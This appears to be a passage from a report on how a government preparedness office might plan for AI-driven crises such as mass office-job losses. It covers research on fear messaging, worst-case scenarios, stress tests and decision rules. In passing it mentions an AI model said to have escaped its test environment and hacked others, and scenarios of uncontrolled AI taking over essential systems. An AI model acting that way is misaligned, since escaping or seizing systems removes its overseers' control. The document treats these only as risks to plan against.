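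*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over fear appeals, in which critics argue that they provoke defensive reactions and rarely succeed. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* cites a 2013 analysis in which threat had an effect only when people felt able to respond, but that analysis covered just six studies.

The critics have a stronger case about what people actually do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both large analyses, also advises against relying on fear alone. In *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), an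 American Psychological Association press release that Medical Xpress republished, she said that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most settings.

Most of this research concerns dangers that individuals can reduce for themselves, for example by booking a breast cancer test. Nobody can stop climate change or mass redundancies alone, and in Bigsby and Albarracín's data the effect size (d) was only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer.

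### Gloomy messages about climate change

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger experiment on a collective danger. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group, which read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. They then asked everyone about their beliefs, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a climate message on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

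The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other exercise, and it did so even among people who doubted climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would fit Witte's model. Other results make this less convincing. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what one was doing about the climate, raised policy support more than any other exercise (by 2.6 per cent), but it also reduced tree planting, as did an appeal to work together. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so some people may have run out of patience. When the researchers accounted for time, some of the reductions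 remained, and five other exercises, not including the gloomy message, appeared to increase planting.

The task was also better at detecting harm than benefit, because 53 per cent of the control group completed all eight pages, and people like them could not have planted more trees whatever message they received.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the exercises would affect Americans. For tree planting, neither group was more accurate than a simple rule such as assuming no effect. An official who feels sure that a bleak briefing will spur people to act, or stop them from acting, should probably test it first.

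### Messages about AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that warnings about extinction do not distract people from harm that is already happening, as some people worry they will. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, three online experiments included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who stayed just as concerned about current problems after reading dramatic warnings. The experiments measured concern, though, and people can be concerned about a problem without acting on it.

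Campaigners have tried to find out which warnings would move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. This does not mean that the extinction messages put anyone off, since one theme has to rank last even if all of them work.

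Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death. The health research gives this explanation limited support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions that the same theory makes about messages mentioning death, and none held up. The campaigners themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

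Their results on jobs are useful to the preparedness office. However, people in focus groups cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A letter about jobs might therefore persuade clerks to register their bank details without persuading them to support a new tax on AI suppliers.

Hopeful and frightening messages seem to build support for different policies. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment in which Americans read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about the danger of extinction from AI. The frightening article raised their estimates of the risk most, but they found it less credible. It had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article increased support for regulation most, because it also persuaded readers that regulation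 could work.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people can hear about catastrophe without giving up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that it should be a global priority. These people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one author campaigns on the issue. The survey also did not track whether anyone acted later.

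Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who rated messages moment by moment. All four groups responded well to a case for safety guardrails that began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. The order may have helped, but so may the guardrails, which gave people something to support. We can't tell which mattered without a randomised comparison.

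### What this says about officials

Almost none of these people were officials. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 145 were university students and 45 were from the general population. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials' opinions in 2022 and 2023, but did not test how alarming or hopeful messages changed them.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to a test on professionals. AI experts read articles and excerpts about AI safety, and their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the increase. People who already have detailed opinions on a subject may be harder to sway in either direction, and that could apply to planners too.

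Officials may respond differently from students. A minister has staff who can check whether a remedy works, and reads unpleasant briefings as part of the job. But a minister can also be blamed for an expensive preparation that turns out to be unnecessary, which gives even a calm person a motive to believe that nothing would help. Neither argument has much evidence behind it. Studies of the public apply more securely to ministers indirectly, because a government that needs votes for a reserve fund has to care how voters respond to warnings.

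Despair is also hard to tell from good judgement. If the office tells the minister that no preparation would help, and the minister turns to other business, that would look like avoidance under Witte's model, but the minister may have drawn the right conclusion from what the office said. The office could test this by offering a short, cheap study of whether the scenario is really hopeless. A minister who had weighed the evidence might well want to see the study, while one who was avoiding the subject would probably keep putting it off.

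## Choosing which challenges to prepare for, and how severe

A study of one doubtful scenario is cheap, but the preparedness office can't study every scenario that a colleague finds alarming, let alone prepare for it. It needs reasons to turn most of them down. Five questions do much of the sorting:

1. Is there a credible mechanism, so that someone can write down the steps that lead there from today?
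2. Would the event exceed what the country can already handle?
3. Can preparation change the result?
4. Must the work start before anyone can see the event coming?
5. Would the same preparation help in other scenarios?

Asking about the mechanism first saves effort, because an official can sketch a mechanism in an afternoon, whereas the question about other scenarios requires going through the whole set. But the office never reconsiders a scenario it drops at the start, so it should judge mechanisms leniently and be stricter on the later questions.

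A mechanism does not have to be likely to be worth preparing for. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal description of how British officials chose risks for the National Security Risk Assessment. They generally wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event happening in the next year. (The description also gives this chance as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.) For an attack, they also accepted evidence that somebody had the intention and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. Planners can apply a similar test to AI. Nobody can calculate the chance that foreign companies will sell AI clerks and keep the profits abroad, but planners can check whether such companies exist, whether employers would buy from them, and whether tax law would let the profits leave the country.

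The officials set aside risks too small to challenge central government. Sarma and colleagues go further and tell planners to favour scenarios that lack adequate preparation. In March 2025, a Canadian think tank ran a workshop in Ottawa with the government's Privy Council Office. The organisers similarly picked five scenarios for 2030 to illustrate largely neglected risks, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios*. In the most extreme scenario, nobody can control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list no way of coping with it once it exists, and instead propose international cooperation to stop anyone from building it.

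As the formula for the value of a preparation showed, whether preparation can change the result depends on the loss it avoids, not on the size of the disaster. If preparation can change the result, the office should still ask whether the work could wait for a warning sign, because it will know more by then.

The last question helps planners avoid relying on one account of how a crisis might happen. When several scenarios had very similar consequences, British officials tried to list only one to represent the group. They could then make one plan for a city without electricity, whatever the cause.

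### The office's list

Suppose the country has 4 million remote office jobs, everyone who loses one claims benefit, and the payment system can handle 5,000 extra claims a week. If employers replace a fifth of those jobs in one year, 800,000 people claim, or about 15,400 a week, and at the end of the year 540,000 are still waiting for money. If the same job losses are spread over six years, about 2,600 people claim each week and the system can process them all.

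| Scenario | Beyond present capacity? | Can the office's preparations help? | Must work start before a warning sign? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast replacement of staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the payment system | Prepare |
| Slow replacement, profits abroad | Not for claims; tax receipts fall gradually | Yes | No | Review each year |
| Slow replacement during a recession | Yes, if the recession is deep | Yes | Yes | Use the preparations for fast replacement |
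| Employers hold back until liability law changes | Yes, once it changes | Yes | Yes | Prepare |
| Payment system fails for a month | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an offline record | Prepare |
| Uncontrolled AI takes over essential systems | Yes | No | Does not apply | Pass to treaty negotiators |

All six have a mechanism that someone can write down, though people disagree about how credible the last one is.

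The minister's three options differ in how many other scenarios they would help in. A faster payment system helps whenever many people claim at once, including in an ordinary recession. A reserve fund helps then too, and also when tax receipts shrink slowly. Retraining helps only where there is new work to train for, so it needs a stronger case than the other two.

### Could AI do the preparing?

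Some people who expect superintelligence would object to nearly everything in the table. They would argue that if developers fail to align it with human interests, humanity will permanently lose power, and the speed of benefit payments won't matter. If developers succeed, the superintelligence will solve the remaining problems better than any civil servant could. On this view, the only useful work is making successful alignment more likely, and preparing for anything else is worth almost nothing.

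MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this the "all or nothing" view and argue against it. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI research effort, once it matched human effort, would grow at least 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold a year and models become ten times more efficient at using it each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

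To show how this could affect decisions, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the eventual decision.

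MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges besides AI taking over, including new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space. They argue that some will arrive before any AI that can solve them. For instance, a group inside a government or company might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and a later superintelligence would then take orders from that group.

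Other challenges have deadlines. Major new agreements on the use of outer space are expected by around 2027, and the last significant one has been in force for nearly sixty years. A bargain between the United States and China may be possible only while neither knows which of them will get superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to make that deal afterwards.

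They would leave some work for later. Searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far faster. Nanotechnology will probably come late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it. *Unbounding the Future* treated it as urgent in 1991. They give it lower priority because they expect it to come late, though it would be just as dangerous if it came.

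This is a good answer to the claim that only alignment matters, but it does not settle how to divide the effort. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 90 per cent likely could accept the whole argument and still spend most of the money on preventing takeover, because the other preparations would help mainly in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. The argument is also somewhat weaker if progress is extremely fast. If superintelligence arrives three months after moderately capable AI, fewer crises can happen in between, though any treaty or law that people wanted by then would still have to be in place beforehand.

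The office faces a smaller version of the question. Its payment system takes three years to build, and by 2029 an AI might write the software in weeks. AI could not so easily speed up parliament's decision to let departments share bank details, or the correction of millions of old records that only the claimants can check. The office should therefore start on the law and the records now and delay as much of the programming as it safely can. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that officials in sensitive posts often cannot use the best AI models because of procurement and confidentiality rules. If nobody changes those rules in time, the office won't be allowed to use the AI help it was counting on.

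### The reasonable worst case and Britain's influenza plans

Once the office has chosen to prepare for fast replacement, it has to decide how fast a replacement to plan for. A system that can pay 8,000 extra claims a week would be too small if a fifth of the jobs disappeared in a year, and one that can pay 80,000 would probably never run at full capacity.

The UK government uses a reasonable worst case to decide how severe a challenge to prepare for. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Because the scenario is bounded, a council can work out how many beds and generators it would need.

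Officials estimate how likely each risk is to occur over the next five years, or two years for attacks because malicious threats change faster, and then place the risk in one of five bands. The lowest band covers anything below 0.2 per cent, so an event expected once in 3,000 years gets the same score as one expected once in 90,000 years. The older method with the 1 in 100,000 floor looked only two years ahead for all risks.

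"Worst plausible" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever writes the scenario. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In 2017 the government assumed that half the population might fall ill and up to 750,000 might die. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, so the scenario was severe enough, but it described the wrong disease. For a new infection other than influenza, the government had expected up to 100 deaths. Mengesha and colleagues stress that its plans did not anticipate a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Its stockpile of influenza drugs was no use against a coronavirus.

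The official inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying on a single worst case, and for planning to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. The 2011 influenza strategy had dismissed any attempt to stop the spread as a waste of resources. That may have been right for influenza, which spreads very quickly. But it meant that planners had treated controlling the spread as hopeless, whereas South Korea, which had prepared differently, later achieved a good deal with testing and tracing.

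The inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already argued in *Building resilience* for using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) now writes worst-case scenarios for seven categories, including diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. The UK government also plans for "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, and puts its chance at 5 to 25 per cent over five years, or roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year. The scenario again has half the population falling ill, though officials say the true share could be higher or lower. A single figure is convenient for ordering hospital beds, but a disease that makes people ill within two days needs a different plan from one that spreads for a week before symptoms appear.

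British officials class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. They assess it separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios of people losing control of AI. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the current register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The register also covers AI as something that makes sudden events worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios for attacks on water, digital infrastructure and police systems, and the UK government notes that AI can make cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch.

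Losing 800,000 office jobs in a year would fit neither category well. But officials using the older method wrote the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period, and the office can do the same. It needs a figure such as "800,000 jobs in twelve months" to measure a payment system against, because "AI reduces office employment" is too vague.

### The design basis and the Fukushima tsunami

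A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events it must be able to withstand. According to the American Nuclear Society, designers of American plants allow for the most severe natural events known or estimated to have happened in the last 10,000 years. The society concludes that a flood as far beyond the design basis as the one at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan should not happen in the United States.

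"Should not happen" is too confident a phrase for a disaster worse than any in the previous 10,000 years. If natural hazards stay as they were, the chance of one at a given site is about 1 in 10,000 next year and about 0.6 per cent over 60 years. For 50 sites whose disasters are independent, the chance that at least one disaster exceeds a site's design basis over those 60 years is about 26 per cent. These are not the chances of an accident, because plants have safety margins. The calculation also assumes that the designers know what happened over the previous 10,000 years.

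Planners at Fukushima knew much less. The plant was designed in 1966 for a 3-metre tsunami, about the height that a wave from an earthquake in Chile had reached nearby six years earlier. The operator, TEPCO, had also dug the site down to a lower level, which made it easier to bring in equipment from the port. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) lists TEPCO's later revisions. After new engineering guidance in 2002, TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres. A 2006 study estimated the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at 1 in 100,000 a year, the same probability that British officials used as their cutoff. In 2008 TEPCO analysed the tsunami that a particular type of earthquake off the Fukushima coast would cause, and the highest result was 15.7 metres.

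On 11 March 2011 a tsunami reached about 15 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It knocked out power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had therefore had an explanation of how such a wave could arise, and a very nearly correct estimate of its height, for three years. According to the International Business Times, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) criticized TEPCO for not acting on warnings and concluded that the Japanese authorities had known of the threat. It is easier now to say which study deserved attention. The 2008 result was hypothetical, a wall high enough to stop such a wave would have been very expensive, and anyone who trusted the 2006 figure could have called the expense absurd.

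TEPCO had far cheaper options than a giant wall, such as watertight doors and a spare generator further uphill. These would also have helped against a 7-metre wave or a burst pipe indoors, so they were worth considering even for people who disagreed about the 15.7-metre estimate.

### Stress tests, forwards and in reverse

Bank regulators set a new worst case every year, partly by following published rules. In *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) imagines that investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. American unemployment rises from 4.5 per cent to 10 per cent by the third quarter of 2027, share prices fall by about 58 per cent and house prices fall by 30 per cent. The Federal Reserve then estimates how much each large bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital (mainly the owners' money, which absorbs losses) to keep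 lending.

The rules make the scenario harsher in good times. In current conditions, unemployment in the scenario has to reach at least 10 per cent, so it rises more when it starts low. The assumed fall in share prices is larger if they have recently risen. They rose by 16 per cent in 2025, and the assumed fall grew from 50 per cent in that year's test to 58 per cent in the next. Without such rules, the tests could raise banks' capital requirements just as a recession began, when cuts in lending would make it worse. Where the rules gave only a range, the Federal Reserve chose most values near the upper third.

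In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in this recession. Their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, still far above the required minimum of 4.5. This is reassuring about one kind of recession, but it doesn't show what would make the banks fail. The foreign part of the Federal Reserve's scenario follows the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and in the domestic part jobs disappear as output and share prices fall. In the office's scenario, clerks lose their jobs while output and profits may well rise. A bank that had lent too much to accountants could therefore still pass the Federal Reserve's test comfortably.

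In a reverse stress test, planners assume the damage first and then work out what could cause it. For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank told 110 banks to suppose that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least 3 percentage points. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would cause this fall, without assuming any new help from governments. When European banking sectors lost capital in past crises, their ratios typically fell by about 2.25 to 2.5 points a year, so a 3-point fall is severe but well short of collapse.

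The banks came up with wars, sanctions, cyber-attacks and interrupted energy supplies. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East. The exercise also uncovered weaknesses in their planning. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. A bank that needs a statistically implausible shock may be very safe, or its model may hardly respond to bad news, which would concern the ECB. Some banks were too optimistic about business growth during the crisis. Many planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if everyone tries them at once.

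The office could ask how many job losses would leave 200,000 people still waiting for a first payment at the end of a year. The present system can handle 260,000 extra claims in that time, so it would take 460,000 losses, or 11.5 per cent of remote office jobs. Even if nobody else claimed, the last person in the queue would wait another 40 weeks.

This shows a mistake in the office's scenarios, which count replacement as fast only if employers replace at least a fifth of the jobs by the end of 2031. They would count a loss of 12 per cent in one year as slow, although it would overwhelm the system. The office should also check its emergency measures as the ECB checked the banks'. If it plans to borrow clerks from the tax authority, it should find out who else plans to, and whether the tax authority could spare them while tax receipts were falling.

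### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

Planners can judge the severity of every scenario well and still end up with a lopsided set. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, American officials wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios and used them to list what the country should be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that twelve of the fifteen concerned terrorism. The others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

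If every scenario counts equally, a preparation that helped against all twelve attacks would be useful in 80 per cent of the scenarios, and one that helped in the other three would be useful in 20 per cent, however often hurricanes strike. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, while the scenarios were still new. Mengesha and colleagues add that the scenarios were still shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

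For their own AI scenarios, they covered every combination of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe. They say this discloses the bias but doesn't remove it. The four subjects are loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber-attacks. Mass unemployment is missing, as it was from the Centre for Future Generations' drivers, so the office would have to add it again.

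### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubted that some plans were meant to work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he examined plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and recovering from nuclear war. Nobody had done any of these things on the scale required. The planners relied on comparisons with smaller tasks that people had managed, such as moving families inland before a hurricane. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" and thought they served mainly to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners themselves, that somebody was in control, so that an organisation could carry on with something dangerous.

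A serious objection to choosing challenges because they look manageable is that planners may have an interest in judging them manageable. A company that wants permission to run oil tankers, for example, has an incentive to conclude that it could clean up the worst plausible spill. Kahn's plans for civil defence are open to the same suspicion.

The office could easily write a fantasy document of its own. To pay 15,400 claims a week without a new system, it has to process 10,400 more than it can now. If one clerk handles 25 a week, it needs 416 extra clerks, and it might plan to borrow them from other departments. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan is no better than the one for evacuating Long Island if nobody knows whether the office has ever borrowed even forty clerks, or how long they took to learn the benefit rules.

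Engineers partly address this by preparing for events beyond the design basis without promising to control them. The Japan Times reports that TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover the combination of failures that the tsunami caused, and that its workers lacked appropriate training. The IAEA urged countries with nuclear power to prepare for natural disasters worse than those their plants' designers had predicted. American plants have since bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry keeps more in two national depots. The pumps can cool a reactor regardless of what cut off its power, so they can be useful even if no one correctly predicted the height of a tsunami.

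Around 2010, under Craig Fugate, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began planning for a "maximum of maximums", a disaster that strikes an area of about 7 million people without warning and kills some 190,000 in the first hours. FEMA wanted a disaster that would overwhelm every level of government. Planners could assume that the usual agencies would cope with a smaller disaster by working harder, but this one forced them to consider what shops, churches and neighbours could do. The scenario still has defined limits, so officials can estimate how many stretchers they would need.

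Clarke could reply that a plan for 190,000 deaths is the biggest fantasy of all, and that would be true if the planners wrote that every injured person would see a doctor. But nobody could use the plan to reassure the public if it listed which hospitals would be full by the first evening and who would then go without treatment.

If the new payment system handles 20,000 extra claims a week, the office can keep up with 1.04 million lost jobs a year, or 26 per cent of the total. The plan should give that number and include a page on what the office would do if job losses exceeded it. The office might then pay everyone who had registered the same flat sum, without checking their claims, and try to recover overpayments later. Some of the money would go to fraudsters, so the minister should decide before the crisis how much fraud to accept.

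## Turning scenarios into preparations

The office now knows which crises it wants to prepare for, but it can't buy every preparation that would help. Suppose it is choosing among three plans. It could wait and respond when the claims arrive. It could plan for the fast crisis alone, with a payment system built only to pay office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Or it could build general capacity, such as accurate records, a law that lets departments share bank details, and staff who know how to pay any kind of claimant. General capacity is less efficient if the crisis is only fast, but it does better if the crisis is also severe, with tax receipts collapsing and the computers failing for a month.

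### Comparing plans by regret

The table gives invented losses in billions, including the cost of each plan. The figure in brackets is the plan's regret, which is how much more it loses in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario.

| Plan | Slow | Fast | Fast and severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 (0) | 90 (60) | 200 (80) | 80 |
| Plan for the fast case alone | 20 (15) | 30 (0) | 170 (50) | 50 |
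| Build general capacity | 15 (10) | 45 (15) | 120 (0) | 15 |

In the fast case the best plan loses 30 and waiting loses 90, so the regret of waiting is 60. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is general capacity. It is the best plan in only one of the three scenarios but is never more than 15 billion worse than the best. That makes it a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios even if it is best in few or none.

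A minister who trusted a forecast might choose differently. If the chances of the slow, fast and severe cases were 30, 60 and 10 per cent, the expected losses would be 75.5 for waiting, 41 for the fast plan and 43.5 for general capacity, so the fast plan would be best. If the slow case had a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, waiting would be best. But these choices can depend on small differences in probability. In the first example, moving four percentage points from the fast case to the severe one would make general capacity best again. Experts disagree by decades about when AI will match people, so they are unlikely to agree on these probabilities to within four percentage points.

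The minister might instead count the scenarios in which each plan keeps the loss below what the country can afford. If that limit is 40 billion, the fast plan succeeds in two scenarios and each of the others in only one. The fast plan also comes out best under this rule, but the rule doesn't account for how badly a plan fails. In the severe case, the fast plan loses 50 billion more than general capacity.

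Minimax regret has its own weakness, because its result can depend on a single scenario. Without the severe case, the fast plan and general capacity tie at 15. Whoever wrote the severe case has therefore more or less made the minister's choice, so the minister should ask how they arrived at 170 and 120.

### Testing a plan in many computed futures

Three scenarios leave most futures untested, so planners who use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, test a plan by computer in hundreds or thousands of futures. They start with a proposed plan and a model that calculates its results. They run the plan through many combinations of assumptions, without first deciding which are likely, and mark the ones in which it fails. They then look for a short description of the conditions that the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. Finally, they revise the plan to deal with those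 conditions and test it again.

The office could do a small version on a spreadsheet. Its plan is the new payment system, which will take three years to build and raise the number of extra claims it can handle each week from 5,000 to 20,000. The office doesn't know when a year-long wave of job losses will begin or how large it will be, so it tests the plan against 100 futures. These combine ten starting dates, from 6 to 60 months away in steps of 6, with ten sizes, from 4 to 40 per cent of the country's 4 million remote office jobs in steps of 4. The plan fails in any future where more than 100,000 people are still waiting for a first payment when the wave ends.

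The plan fails in 53 of the futures. Two short descriptions cover 50 of these failures. In the first, the wave starts within two years and takes at least 12 per cent of the jobs. In the second, it takes at least 32 per cent, whenever it starts. The plan fails in every future that fits either description. Analysts check both how many of the failures a description covers and how many of the futures it covers are failures, because a description that covered all the failures by covering nearly every future would be useless to the office.

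The failures point to a gap before the system is ready, so the office adds the flat payments from its emergency plan. If it can set these up in six months and use them to pay another 10,000 people a week, the number of failures drops to 23, all in waves that start within two and a half years and take at least 24 per cent of the jobs. The office can now consider whether to prepare for those as well or tell the minister plainly that it has not.

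The 53 per cent is the share of the office's test cases in which the first plan failed, not its probability of failing. If the office had tried sizes only up to 20 per cent, it would have found fewer failures, but the actual risk would have been the same.

Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. The agency's long-term plan relied heavily on recycled water and on refilling its groundwater. In about a quarter of some 450 computed futures, the plan cost far more than the agency expected. These futures tended to combine much less rain, a large fall in the water that the agency could import, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater. Lempert and Groves found that the agency could avoid most of these outcomes by saving more water straight away, checking its supplies regularly, and adding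 projects when supplies fell short.

A water agency has decades of rainfall records and a good idea of how water moves through the ground, but nobody has a comparable model of how employers respond to AI. The office's spreadsheet also assumes that the new system will arrive on time, so computing more futures would not show what happens if it is a year late unless someone also varied the delivery date.

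### From scenarios to capabilities

Capability-based planning is useful to an office that does not yet have a plan to test. Planners go through a set of scenarios, ask what the organisation would have to be able to do in each, and build the abilities that come up often or matter most. The British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities this way in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI crises that August.

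Three yes-or-no questions divide each of the four classes of crisis, which range from loss of control to cyber attacks. For cyber attacks, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways for each class, which makes 32 combinations in total. The library has 28 scenarios by one count and 29 by another, so at least three combinations must have no scenario.

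They describe a capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use, and they listed 65. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and asks three yes-or-no questions, which work as gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

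The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis). The rater also scores the side effects of using it from 1 (nothing beyond the money and effort spent) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger).

Many measures work best before anyone would be willing to use them. The rater steps through the scenario and stops at the first moment when the need exists, the government could reach the target, and a well-meaning government would know it should act and agree to do so. The rater scores effectiveness and side effects at that moment. The test of improvisation uses a later moment, the last one before delay makes the result worse, which gives an unprepared government the benefit of the doubt.

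The office's flat payments show how the ratings work. If the payment system fails for a month, claimants need another way to get money, so the capability applies. The office could not improvise flat payments without an offline list of claimants, and the response would fail without the payments. They might score 2 for effectiveness, because people would get some money but often the wrong amount, and 2 for side effects, because some would later have to repay money they had spent.

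Whether a capability is worth having depends on the decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues compared five rules and, for each one, ranked capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they met it.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | There is a need for it, it helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
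| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Flat payments pass the no-regret and load-bearing rules here and fail the other three. (A capability can be "no-regret" in this sense and still carry regret in the sense of the office's table, since the rule does not compare it with anything better that the money could have bought.)

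In the pilot, mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share, so coordination seems to be widely useful but rarely enough on its own.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. That would be useful, but some of the agreement among the five rules comes from their design. They all count only capabilities that help at least partly, so a capability that helps in many scenarios has an advantage under most of the rules.

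A government could improvise more of its response to biological and cyber attacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work, than to loss of control or concentration of power. The shortfall between what the scenarios called for and what a government could put together at short notice was 38 per cent of the ratings for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyber attacks, compared with 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power.

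Loss of control was also the hardest to prepare for partially. Some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. Making one of them completely reliable would raise that to 31 per cent. A government that buys such capabilities one at a time will gain little protection until it has nearly all of them. In a scenario about winning the race to AGI, by contrast, none of the 13 was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues think that either their list has a gap or the problem does not belong to emergency response. In the second case, the office would pass it to the treaty negotiators.

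These findings rest on 13 of the 65 capabilities, or 364 of the 1,820 possible pairings with the 28 scenarios, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. The team did the rating itself because it lacked time to recruit a panel of experts, and it describes the numbers as illustrative. It also gave every scenario equal weight, and concedes that this is a choice too, because the most common kinds of scenario in the library then count the most, as terrorism did in the American scenarios. The office can copy the procedure with more confidence than the rankings.

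Two of the recommendations would cost very little. A government could name in advance the institution that will lead in each type of crisis, and check which contacts it already has with AI companies and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover when to pay for the more expensive capabilities.

### Signposts and triggers

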